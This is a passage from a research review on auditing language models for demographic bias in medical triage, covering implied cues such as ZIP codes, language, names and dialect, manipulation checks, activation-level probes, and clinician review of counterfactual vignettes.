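The absence of a clear effect in Claude and GPT is therefore largely a ceiling effect. A model that already sends 98 or 100 percent of patients to the emergency room has almost no room to send poorer patients more often. A wealthy ZIP code did not lower Claude's rate to anywhere near its 63 percent rate for privately insured patients, but the results do not show that Claude and GPT ignore ZIP codes. Wong discarded a pilot with abdominal symptoms because every patient was sent to the emergency room, and the ZIP code results for these two models have nearly the same problem, so milder symptoms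 would make a better test.

### What a ZIP code adds, and what the answers omit

Because American neighbourhoods are often segregated, a ZIP code can suggest a patient's race as well as their income. It can also suggest a crowded city district or a nearby hospital. Wong did not control for racial composition or population density. If only income affected Gemini's answers, the gap should grow with the difference in income, but each gap in the table has a margin of error of about 10 points, too wide to show whether it does. Pairs of ZIP codes with similar incomes but different racial composition would help separate the effect of race from that of income.

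Wong also considered whether Gemini was reacting to famous places. This is unlikely because the effect also appeared in little-known ZIP codes, but race or density could still explain it.

Gemini's written reasoning doesn't settle the question. None of its 2,100 answers to prompts with ZIP codes mentioned income, cost, access to care or location. With the stated cues, its average danger rating stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10 while the referral rate moved from 23 to 73 percent. Wong suggests that the model assumes poorer patients will struggle to get an appointment. This fits the direction of the effect, but nothing in the answers confirms it. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) found a similar omission when models choose a physician for a patient. The physician's gender and ethnicity each affected the choice slightly, yet each appeared in at most 0.03 percent of the stated reasons,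 so researchers who read only a model's explanations would miss such effects.

Wong then told the models to ignore occupation, insurance and address, and to judge urgency by the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. Gemini's ZIP code gap fell from 11.4 to 5.8 points, though it widened in the Bay Area. Claude's spread for stated cues disappeared. Judging urgency by the worst plausible cause would raise referrals for everyone, so some of this improvement may be another ceiling effect.

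### The language of the prompt

The language a patient writes in can suggest where they live. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly the same headache case in six languages, 30 times each. A second set of prompts added a sentence, in the same language, saying the patient was in the United States.

| Language | Emergency referrals, no location | Emergency referrals, United States |
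|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 0% | 46.7% |

Wong argues that Gemini infers the country from the language and then follows that country's medical habits, such as visiting a clinic first in Japan. The English prompts support this, since placing the patient in Tokyo lowered the referral rate from 30 to 6.7 percent, and placing the patient in Mumbai lowered it to zero.

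Poor understanding of Japanese is unlikely to explain the zero referral rate, because Gemini rated the danger at about 8 out of 10 in every language. Wong also had Gemini translate the Japanese message into English before answering it, a check known as back-translation. The referral rate rose from zero to 36.7 percent, close to the rate for the original English message, so the Japanese text must have contained the necessary facts.

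But the country cannot be the whole explanation. If language mattered only as a clue to location, the rate should have been about the same in every language once the prompt said that the patient was in the United States. Instead, it was 40 percent in English and 96.7 percent in Chinese. A patient who writes in Chinese from the United States may be an immigrant who has trouble finding a doctor, so the added sentence may have changed more than the location. Wong also wrote the prompts by hand, without independent checks by native speakers or clinicians, so small differences in how the symptoms sounded may have contributed.

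The invariance assumption does not hold across countries, because the best place to seek care depends on the local health system. Gemini's advice may suit a Japanese speaker in Tokyo but not a Hindi speaker in San Francisco. Wong proposes telling the model which country the patient is in, or having the model ask.

The location study also raises a problem with the wealth study. "Postcode" is a British word, so the patient from "one of the nicer postcodes" may have seemed to live outside the United States. That could partly explain why Gemini's referral rate was lowest for this patient.

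### Patients who tell the story differently

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices. The clinical voice resembles a doctor's summary. In the socioeconomic voice, the patient also mentions worries about money and work. In the cultural voice, the patient refers to family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. A separate check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts.

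Twelve open models averaged 63.5 percent accuracy on vignettes written in the clinical voice, 54.6 percent in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1 percent in the cultural voice. In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia denies seeing "phantoms or spirits", but eight of 11 models diagnosed Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. With the clinical version's wording, "no hallucinations", eight of the 11 correctly diagnosed frontotemporal dementia.

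The patients' accounts differ from the clinical summaries in much more than voice. They are more than twice as long, only about half give the patient's age in figures, and most add a detail that could matter medically, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues checked whether these differences explained the drop in accuracy. In 106 questions where both patient accounts gave the age and added almost nothing relevant, accuracy was still 6.5 points lower. It was also 6.8 points lower in 84 socioeconomic retellings that happened to include the entire original vignette, so missing facts cannot be the full explanation.

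The study lacks a first-person account of the same length that mentions neither money nor culture. Both patient voices lowered accuracy by similar amounts (8.9 and 10.4 points), which would be expected if long personal stories were harder for the models to follow. Singh and colleagues also generated the patient voices with a more random setting than the clinical voice, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Their results are good evidence that these models do worse when patients tell their own stories, but not that the models are biased against poor patients or particular cultures.

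Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made smaller changes to cancer patients' messages and to health questions from Reddit. They tested four models and asked, among other things, whether the patient should manage the problem at home. They also ran the unchanged messages again and subtracted the rate at which answers changed anyway, so their figures measure changes above the instability floor:

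| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice on managing at home |
|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 points |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 points |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 points |
| Typing errors | 7.0 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 points |
| All capitals | 5.4 points |

Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice only slightly more often than typing errors did. Without that comparison, the 7.8 points might have looked like a clear sign of gender bias.

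Gourabathina and colleagues also found that the edits often led to worse advice for women than for men. Extra spaces, for example, caused about 7 percent more errors for female patients. But the women and men in this comparison had different medical problems, so it was not a counterfactual test. The gaps persisted when they removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed, but this comparison has the same problem. A model may guess "woman" because of the symptoms, and those symptoms may be harder to judge.

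Real conversations are a more natural implied cue. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) took 8,011 conversations between people and chatbots and followed each with a new question, such as whether to seek medical help for a symptom. A doctor confirmed that the answers should not depend on who was asking. Llama 3 answered Black and White users differently on just under half of the medical questions, and across all of them was more likely to advise Black users to seek care. The study selected the questions on which each model was least certain, so the share of differing answers is higher than it would be for ordinary questions. People from different groups may also discuss different subjects, so the effect may come from the topic of the earlier conversation rather than the user's way of speaking.

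Changing a prompt's dialect can similarly change its clarity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used a language model to translate prompts from Standard American English into African American English. A translation can make a symptom sound vaguer or stronger. Kearney and colleagues cite studies in which models reasoned less accurately about text in African American English. A wrong diagnosis after such a translation may come from misunderstanding the words, prejudice against the speaker, or both. Either cause harms the patient, but the two require different remedies.

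### Notes that cast doubt on the patient

The wording of doctors' notes can also affect how a model assesses a patient. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 phrases with wording that doubted, blamed or insulted the patient. In one pair, a man who "still has 10/10 pain" is instead described as "insisting" that his pain is still a 10.

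All nine models recommended less intensive care when given the stigmatizing versions of the notes. One stigmatizing sentence was enough to change the decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. Sentences expressing doubt about the patient's symptoms reduced the recommended treatment the most. Huang and colleagues also varied the patient's name, age, gender and race across 128 versions of each note, and these details had far less influence than the stigmatizing wording.

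The paper concludes that the main danger is shifting from open demographic prejudice to implicit bias. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because a doctor's tone does not in itself indicate the patient's race. If doctors use a certain tone more often about some groups, a model that responds to tone could pass on their unfairness without reacting to race at all.

Some of the edits also change the medical information. "Range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" describes pain, while "poor effort" suggests that the patient did not try. Another pair replaces "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" with "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A careful doctor might prescribe differently after reading the second version, so the invariance assumption is doubtful for these phrases, though much safer for pairs like "has" and "insists".

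Asking a model to rewrite the note in neutral language before making a decision did not help much, but the accuracy gap halved when Singh and colleagues had models turn the patient's story into a clinical summary. A summary can leave out worries about rent, but a doctor's doubt looks like a clinical finding and may stay in the rewritten note. Rewriting also carries risks, since about a third of the summaries of patient accounts gave an age that the patient had not stated.

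### When an implied cue becomes a stated one

Whether a cue is stated or implied depends on the attribute being tested. Vedula and colleagues use "is homeless" to imply poverty, while Omar and colleagues use "homeless" as a stated label for housing. A patient who says she skipped her tablets because she couldn't afford them has almost stated that she is poor, and has also given the model a medical reason for her getting worse.

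Models can also treat first names like labels. In an example from Vedula and colleagues, a small Llama model declined to stereotype a person when the prompt used the word Muslim or the name Mohammed, but did stereotype a person who "prays five times a day". If training has taught models to be careful about well-known names, replacing "Black" with "Jamal" may still trigger that caution.

### Whether implied cues reveal more bias

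Most of the clinical evidence is against the guarded-answer hypothesis. Gemini responded about twice as strongly to stated wealth as to ZIP codes. Claude responded only to stated wealth, although a ceiling effect makes its result hard to interpret. Referrals differed by at most 30 points between any two languages, while stating that the patient was in the United States raised them by 47 to 77 points in every language except English.

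A weaker response to an implied cue does not prove that a model is unguarded, though, because the model is less sure of the attribute. Suppose that saying "uninsured" instead of "insured" raises referrals by 40 points. Suppose also that the model puts the chance of being uninsured at 5 percent for a patient from the richer ZIP code and 30 percent for one from the poorer code. If the ZIP code matters only as a clue to insurance, its expected effect is

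> 40 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 10 points

A 20-point effect would be half the size of the effect of stating the patient's insurance, but still twice what the model's guess about insurance can explain. That could be a sign of guarding, or the ZIP code could convey something besides insurance. Wong did not measure what the models inferred, so the results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Wealth and location are also weak tests of the hypothesis, because developers have less reason to make a model cautious about the word "uninsured" than about "Black". For race, Young and Matthews compared stated labels with names in pain cases and found no significant bias with either. An unbiased model would produce this result, but so would a model that is cautious about distinctively Black names as well as stated race.

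## Tests of whether models read the cue as intended

Another possible explanation for Young and Matthews's null result with names is that the models never connected the names with race. To rule this out, a researcher needs a manipulation check, which tests whether the cue changed what the model infers about the patient. The simplest check is to ask the model, in a separate session, what race, sex or income the patient probably has. With an open model, researchers can also look for the inference in its internal activity.

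A null result is little evidence that a model is unbiased unless the study checks that the model reads the cue as intended. Suppose stating a patient's race changes a model's referral rate by 10 percentage points, but the model connects the patient's name with race only one time in ten. The name will then produce a gap of about 1 point. Detecting a gap a tenth of the size takes about a hundred times as many answers, so a study of ordinary size would miss it.

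### One group, four cues

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues ran the largest test of whether different cues for the same group have the same effect. They wrote 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for healthcare, salary or legal advice, and gave them to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, and to GPT-5.2. In a typical healthcare prompt, the user has had unexplained weight loss for two days and asks whether to see a doctor. The model must answer yes or no, and the right answer does not depend on race or gender.

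The prompts signalled a Black or White, male or female user in four ways:

- a first name, in a note of what the model supposedly remembers about the user, with 200 names from each of three lists
- African American English, which signals race only, in translations that a native speaker checked
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- a stated label such as "Black male", in the same kind of memory note

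For each prompt, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then correlated these shifts across prompts for each pair of cues. A correlation of 1 means the two cues have the same pattern of effects, and 0 means their effects are unrelated.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
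| Same group, conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and stated labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversations and other cue types | 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and other cue types | 0.49 |
| Same group, average across different cue types | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue type | 0.98 |

The kind of cue affected the answers more than the group it was meant to signal. A typically Black name changed the answers in almost the same way as a typically White name. A Black name and African American English should both signal a Black user, but they changed the answers in quite different ways. In a smaller set of repeated runs, GPT-5.2 answered yes to between 72 and 92 percent of the healthcare questions, depending on the kind of cue. Under any one cue, its rates for Black and White users differed by at most about 8 percent.

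The highest correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because Tonneau and colleagues measured every shift from the same no-cue answer. That baseline came from at most three runs per prompt, while the answer for each racial group averaged over 100 names. Even if names had no effect, subtracting the same noisy baseline from both groups would give a correlation near 1. Randomness also lowers the figure for dialect, because each prompt has only one translation. But if neither names nor dialect had any effect, the correlation between their shifts would still be about 0.7, so 0.49 suggests a real difference.

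The choice of cue also affected which group seemed to be at a disadvantage. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight. Tonneau and colleagues then identified the most common conclusion in each combination. A study with a single cue would have reached a different one in 23 of 71 cases for race (32.4 percent) and 14 of 62 for gender (22.6 percent).

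They describe these studies as getting the direction wrong, which is a little too strong. "No difference" was one of the three possible conclusions, so some of the disagreements are between a small gap and no gap. For race in healthcare advice, six of 24 cues disagreed with the majority. Five of those six were for GPT-5.2, where only three of the eight cues supported the "majority" view.

### What the models inferred

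Tonneau and colleagues also ran a manipulation check. They showed each model the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue that each model classified as Black:

| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Name (lowest and highest list) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
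| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Most of the implied cues therefore failed as signals of race. GPT-5.2 did worst on a list that includes Tyrone, Jamal and Lakisha. It also includes Maurice and Jerome, the two names that failed Bertrand and Mullainathan's check with people in Chicago.

Names sometimes convey race as intended. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) varied names in hiring, lending and triage cases, and the models they tested identified the intended race almost perfectly. The cases included surnames as well as first names, which may explain much of the difference from tests in which names failed. Researchers can't assume that a check on one set of names and prompts holds for another, so they should run it on the prompts they use.

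A cue can also change a model's advice when the model does not report the trait the cue is meant to signal. OLMo2-7B never classified a user as Black based on dialect, yet it recommended a doctor about 8 percent more often when the question was in African American English. The most likely explanation is that the model responded to the wording itself. An audit without a manipulation check would have attributed this difference to race.

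Tonneau and colleagues conclude that models respond more to the race they infer than to the race the researcher intended. Llama's healthcare answers support this. It recommended care 5 points more often when it classified the user as Black, while intended race made a difference of only 0.4 points after accounting for inferred race. GPT-5.2's healthcare answers show the opposite pattern, with a difference of zero for inferred race and 1.3 points for intended race. A model's stated guess about a user's race may not be what influences its advice.

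### What else a name suggests

A model that recognises the race a name is meant to signal may also infer other things about the patient. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports 44,170 ratings of 600 full names by 4,026 people in the United States. On average, people identified the intended race for 85 percent of names from their own group and 71 percent of names from other groups. They also assumed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes, and they were about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone was a citizen if the name was Hispanic than if it was White. A model that makes similar assumptions might change its advice because it predicts that the patient will have trouble getting insurance.

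In Europe, names can also signal religion. Martiniello and Verhaeghe (2022), in *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?*, asked 990 Belgians about 180 names. Nearly everyone recognised the Moroccan names as foreign, but only 34 percent of answers identified them as Moroccan, and only 11 percent of answers about Congolese names identified the country. Respondents rated Moroccan names as religious in 46 percent of answers and Belgian names in 12 percent. They also linked Moroccan names to a lower social class far more often than they did Belgian names. About 40 percent of the answers were "don't know". The questions may have prompted some of these stereotypes.

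Language models make similar associations. Morla and colleagues found that the social status models inferred from a name varied with the race the name suggested, so they describe any gap in their benchmark as a response to everything the name conveys. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Black people as lower-class in 12 percent of answers and White people in 4 percent. However, each group had only about 50 answers, so these percentages represent about six and two answers.

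Names also suggest age. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), every model tended to choose popular names and names that people associate with women, older people and White people. One of Tonneau and colleagues' lists of names for Black women includes Hattie and Mamie, while another includes Jalayah and Jamyah, so they probably suggest different generations. Stating the patient's age in the vignette reduces this problem, but a name like Mamie may then seem odd for a 20-year-old.

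*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that when a model links a surname to an elite university, this shows only that the model associates the name with status. Researchers still have to test whether the association changes the model's decisions.

### Why one name is not enough

Names for the same group also carry different associations. Belgian respondents rated Congolese names as religious in 20 to 54 percent of their answers, depending on the name. If a study uses only Greg for White men and only Jamal for Black men, it can't separate the effect of race from the other associations of those two names. Running each name a thousand times doesn't help, because those associations are present in every run.

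Suppose that individual names shift a model's referral rate by random amounts with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that race has no effect. With k names per group, the standard deviation of the gap between two groups is

> 3 × √(2 ÷ k)

The uncertainty is 4.2 points with one name per group, 3 points with two and 1.3 points with ten. Young and Matthews therefore used two names per group in their first experiment. This lets them check whether results differ between names in the same group, but much of the uncertainty remains.

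Using more names for each group can't remove an association that most of the group's names share, such as social class. Researchers can use the ratings from Crabtree and colleagues to choose Black and White names with similar perceived income and education. They can also vary class separately. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) tests gender with Spanish names that have no clear class association. It then tests whether a gender gap depends on class, using first names and surnames that signal high or low status for both men and women.

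Tests that use names matched on class are narrower, however, because real patients' names often signal race and class together, and a hospital may want to know how a model responds to that combination. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) reviews the problems with using names as a stand-in for race or gender. Three of its authors are trans and expect that common software for inferring such traits could not interpret their names. Anyone who sorts real patients by name will misclassify some of them, but this problem doesn't arise with invented patients because they have no true identity to get wrong.

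### Looking for the cue inside the model

Asking a model about a patient shows only its stated answer, so some researchers instead look for race and gender in the model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes text. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. They took activations from "The patient is Male" and inserted them while OLMo-7B-Instruct was writing a case of multiple sclerosis.

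Before patching, 94 percent of the patients in these cases were women. When the researchers patched a single middle layer and at least doubled the strength of the inserted activations, every patient was a man. Race was harder to change because the relevant information was spread over more layers.

The researchers then took real hospital notes on patients with anxiety, removed words that revealed gender, patched in a gender or race, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model predicted depression 3.5 points more often for women than for men, and 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for White ones. When asked, it stated the intended gender in about 95 percent of answers and the intended race in 76 to 79 percent, so the manipulation had mostly worked.

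This method avoids the side effects of a name or a dialect, because the text of the note stays the same. But the gaps do not by themselves show bias. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so the invariance assumption is doubtful for this question.

A model's internal signal for race can also reflect other concepts. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into thousands of features that each ideally represent one concept. In Google's Gemma 2 models, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use and incarceration.

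When this feature was strengthened, the share of patients predicted to become belligerent rose by 51 points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening the corresponding feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models usually named the intended race when asked but never mentioned it in their reasoning, so reading a model's explanation is a poor manipulation check.

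Ahsan and Wallace's experiment may change more than the patient's race, though they describe it as changing only that. They found that the feature they used also responds to cocaine and incarceration, so it may make a patient seem dangerous for those reasons. A text cue that fails information equivalence has the same problem, except that here the associations are inside the model.

Removing race-related features had mixed results. When the smaller model wrote cases of cocaine abuse, removing one feature reduced the share of Black patients from 88 to 46 percent. On realistic clinical tasks, removing several changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by less than 3 percent. Race may be harder to separate from medical concepts in a long clinical note, so finding no effect from removing a few features doesn't show that the model ignored race.

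*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) compared stated race with race implied by facts such as the patient's language or country of origin, using sentences from real clinical notes. In three open models, the two kinds of cue activated partly different neurons. Stated cues for Black patients were linked to words such as "African" and "black", and implied cues to places such as Haiti and the Caribbean. This may help explain why different cues for the same group have different effects.

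The models also misread some implied cues. When Llama-3.1-8B had to classify patients as White, Black or Asian, it labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Russian was the most common language among the White patients, so a researcher who used a Russian interpreter to imply a White immigrant might unknowingly be testing a patient the model classifies as Asian. Altering the neurons for stated race corrected about 80 percent of Llama's errors of this kind. Hu and colleagues did not test whether altering these neurons also changed a diagnosis or treatment.

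### The patient a model assumes

A model may fill in a detail that a vignette leaves out, so a vignette without a cue is not necessarily neutral. In the multiple sclerosis cases, Ahsan and colleagues found that the model encoded gender information at the name of the disease, so a diagnosis alone can suggest a man or a woman.

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, tested this directly in February 2026. Clinicians wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. The researchers removed every mention of sex and asked four models, ten times per case, whether the patient was male or female. They then repeated the test with the option to decline:

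| Model | Answered "female" when forced to choose | Declined when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% |

All four models labelled every psychiatry patient female and every cardiology patient male. But the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one case, and ten repeats of one case are weak evidence about a whole specialty. A forced guess also doesn't show that a model firmly assumes the patient's sex, since the models often declined to guess when allowed to. GPT-4o-mini guessed "female" 70 percent of the time when it had to choose, but always declined when it had the option.

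Tsintsiper and colleagues also asked models for the five most likely diagnoses when the case did state the patient's sex. The lists for men and women differed by at least one diagnosis in 58 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model. They combined ten runs for each list, which reduces random variation, but did not compare two sets of runs for the same sex. Some of these differences may therefore be random.

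If a model does assume a sex, the base case becomes a mixture of the two labelled versions. Let p be the chance that the model treats the patient as a woman:

> base-case rate = p × rate for women + (1 − p) × rate for men

Suppose a model sends 90 percent of men and 80 percent of women with a certain kind of chest pain to the emergency department. If it treats an unlabelled patient as a man, adding "woman" lowers the rate by 10 points and adding "man" changes nothing, which looks like bias against women. If it treats an unlabelled patient as a woman, adding "man" raises the rate by 10 points and adding "woman" changes nothing, which looks like favouritism towards men. The gap between men and women is the same in both cases.

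In Wong's headache study, one model's results fit this formula. For 38-year-olds, Gemini's emergency referral rate without a stated gender was exactly halfway between its rates for men and women. GPT-5.4-mini's rate without a stated gender was higher than its rate for either men or women, which a mixture of the two can't explain. But it exceeded the rate for men by only two answers out of 30, so the difference could be chance.

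The same problem affects race. In the check by Tonneau and colleagues, Llama and OLMo2 classified nearly all users without a racial cue as White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". For the first two models, comparing a Black patient with an unlabelled one may amount to comparing a Black patient with a White one, and adding "White" may appear to have no effect. A neutral control, such as a sentence about a green coat, doesn't solve this because the model can still assign the patient a race. This is another reason to compare the labelled variants with each other, and to use the unlabelled case only to find out which race, if any, the model assigns by default.

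## Expert review of whether the altered cases are clinically plausible

A model's answer is hard to interpret if a cue makes the case strange, even when the model reads the cue as intended. A doctor would hesitate over a 70-year-old student or a man who takes an oral contraceptive, and a model may react to the same oddity. Researchers therefore ask clinicians to review their cases before the test. Most of these reviews have covered the base cases or the answer key, and few have checked whether each cue suits the patient.

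### Coherence, fit and the right answer

A reviewer can judge three things about a variant:

- **Coherence:** whether the symptoms, test results and history could belong to one patient.
- **Fit:** whether the cue suits the rest of the case.
- **Answer:** whether the right answer is still the same as in the base case, which is the invariance assumption applied to a single case.

Changing a patient's insurance can easily create a conflict with the rest of the case. Medicare, the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over, also covers younger people with long-term disabilities or kidney failure. If a variant gives Medicare to an apparently healthy 30-year-old, it either contains a mistake or implies a serious condition that the case never mentions.

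A custom can also be plausible in itself but not fit the case. A patient's chest pain might begin during evening prayer at a mosque, but not if, in the base case, the pain woke him at four in the morning. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) warns that a model can reproduce recognisable cultural behaviour, such as deference or addressing someone as family, where it doesn't suit the situation.

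A demographic cue can also be plausible and still change the correct answer. Fasting during Ramadan is an ordinary detail about a Muslim patient, but if the patient takes insulin, fasting makes low blood sugar a more likely cause of fainting.

Automatic edits produce cruder misfits. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a phrase giving age, race and sex to the start of 150 exam questions, with a default age of 45. One question already described a 25-year-old woman with double vision, so a variant began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". The medical model MedGemma 27B changed its answer under four of the six phrases. Age affects the likely cause of double vision, so the change may have nothing to do with race or sex. Another question asked about the statistics of a study and had no patient. The phrases changed 20.3 percent of answers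 across all questions and models, but Deb Purkayastha and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and do not claim that it isolates the effect of race or sex.

Some implausible swaps are easy to predict. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, swapped the patient's gender in 9,346 vignettes and left out 22 because the complaint, such as one related to pregnancy, made a swap implausible. A rule based on the complaint would miss a man whose medication list still includes an oral contraceptive.

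### What reviewers checked in four studies

| Study | Reviewers | Cases reviewed | What they judged | Blind? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, preprint | A primary care physician and an emergency physician | 200 of 500 base cases | Coherence, and absence of demographic details | Not stated | No figure; fewer than 5% of cases needed revision |
| Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri | One clinician | All 1,350 cultural variants | Whether the right answer was unchanged | Not stated | Impossible with one reviewer |
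| Logé and colleagues (Q-Pain) | Two internal medicine physicians who had not written the cases | A random selection of unstated size | Credibility, coherence, and enough information to decide | Not stated | Both approved every case |
| Young and Matthews, six new cases | None | None | Nothing | – | – |

The two physicians in the preprint by Omar and colleagues independently checked, among other things, that the patient's age and vital signs matched the complaint. If the 300 cases they did not read were of similar quality, up to about 15 also needed revision. This is a small problem, because a flaw in a base case appears in every variant and so does not by itself create a difference between groups.

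More importantly, this review covered the cases before the team added any labels. The 23 labels turned 500 cases into 11,500 labelled variants, and the preprint describes no check of whether each label suited its case. The design applied every label to every case, so the models must have answered questions about a 70-year-old with severe chest pain who was labelled a "student".

Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri had a clinician read every variant, but nobody checked this clinician's judgement. The agreement score of 0.76 in their paper is for two people labelling 50 of the models' explanations, not for the clinician's review. They also concede that a cultural detail can hint at a difference in lifestyle or access to care, even if the right answer stays the same.

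The two physicians' unanimous approval in Q-Pain means little unless we know how many cases they read. If they read ten, about a quarter of the 55 cases could still be flawed. A review of the finished variants might also have caught a problem with the list of names for Black men, which includes Mattie, mostly a woman's name in the United States. Each name appeared once in each of five sets of cases, so five of the 50 prompts about a Black man called him Mattie.

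Young and Matthews used six cases that no clinician had reviewed, including one about a 24-year-old in a sickle cell crisis. The experiment presents this patient as White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. The need for pain relief is the same in all four versions, but the disease is rare in White Americans, a problem that a clinician would probably have noticed. The White man is the reference patient in every comparison. A model might rate his pain lower because his diagnosis is unlikely, which would hide a bias against Black patients in that case. This case alone can't explain the study's null result, since the 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain led to the same conclusion.

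### How to make a review more informative

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) studies how models match patients to clinical trials, and has a clinician check altered patient charts. The clinician sees the original and altered charts side by side, with every edit highlighted. An edit passes only if it does what it was meant to do, adds no new reason to exclude the patient and leaves the chart coherent. The clinician also writes a one-line reason for the decision. A bias study could improve its review by using almost the same form, with separate boxes for coherence, fit and answer.

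Rating realism on a scale, rather than with a yes or no, lets reviewers record that a case is odd but possible. *SimSUM* (2024), a set of simulated medical records, uses a five-point scale. A physical examination scores 5 if it contains exactly what the rater would check, and 4 if it has one or two elements the rater would probably have skipped but could imagine a colleague including.

Highlighting the edits speeds up review, but it also shows reviewers which text to be suspicious of, or what the researchers hope they will approve. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) used a blind test of coherence. A human expert and several language models judged 50 original and 50 altered records, and the study reports that the altered ones were difficult to tell from the originals. A test with one human expert and 100 records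 can reveal obvious flaws but may miss subtle ones. It also can't show whether the right treatment stayed the same, because an altered record can look natural and still describe a patient who needs a different drug.

*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more thorough review, but of newly generated cases rather than counterfactual variants. Its system writes cases of post-traumatic stress disorder from a diagram of how a patient's memories, beliefs and habits keep the disorder going. Two doctors practised on six cases and discussed their disagreements, then scored 330 others without knowing which model had written each case or whether it had used the diagram. A further 100 licensed clinicians gave 1,600 ratings. They judged 15 percent of the diagram-based cases to be machine-written, compared with 78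 percent of those based only on the patient's demographic details. Clinicians can therefore notice large differences in realism without knowing how each case was produced.

Oren and colleagues also report agreement in a form that corrects for chance, which matters when reviewers approve nearly everything. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95 percent of cases at random, without reading them. They will agree on

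> 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent

of the cases. A raw agreement of 90 percent is therefore no evidence that anyone read carefully. Researchers can also plant a few cases with deliberate flaws, such as the 70-year-old student, and report how many the reviewers catch.

Reviewers disagree most about fairness. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders judged that a model's answers should be the same for 91 percent of the counterfactual pairs. A study that assumed the answers should always be the same would have counted a justified difference in the other 9 percent as bias. The graders found bias in 26 percent of cases overall, but the rate varied between graders by more than chance would explain (P = 0.002), so the result depends partly on who does the grading.

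Medical training also doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a cultural detail is accurate. For *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), 54 psychiatrists audited every scenario for clinical realism, demographic plausibility and cultural fidelity. The study did not match them to the cultures they reviewed, and it describes their approval as necessary but insufficient. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), a non-medical study, recruited reviewers from each culture, who judged 96 of 100 scenarios plausible and 90 free of stereotypes. At least six scenarios were therefore both plausible and stereotyped, so a reviewer who is asked only about plausibility will approve some stereotyped scenarios.

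### Why a model should not be the only judge

Reading thousands of variants is slow and expensive, so many teams give the job to a language model. Pfohl and colleagues built part of EquityMedQA by having Google's Med-PaLM 2 write 815 variations on 20 questions. Automatic filters then removed pairs whose demographics were implausible or whose two versions differed too much. Automated review is a sensible first pass, but it has several weaknesses when it is the only check.

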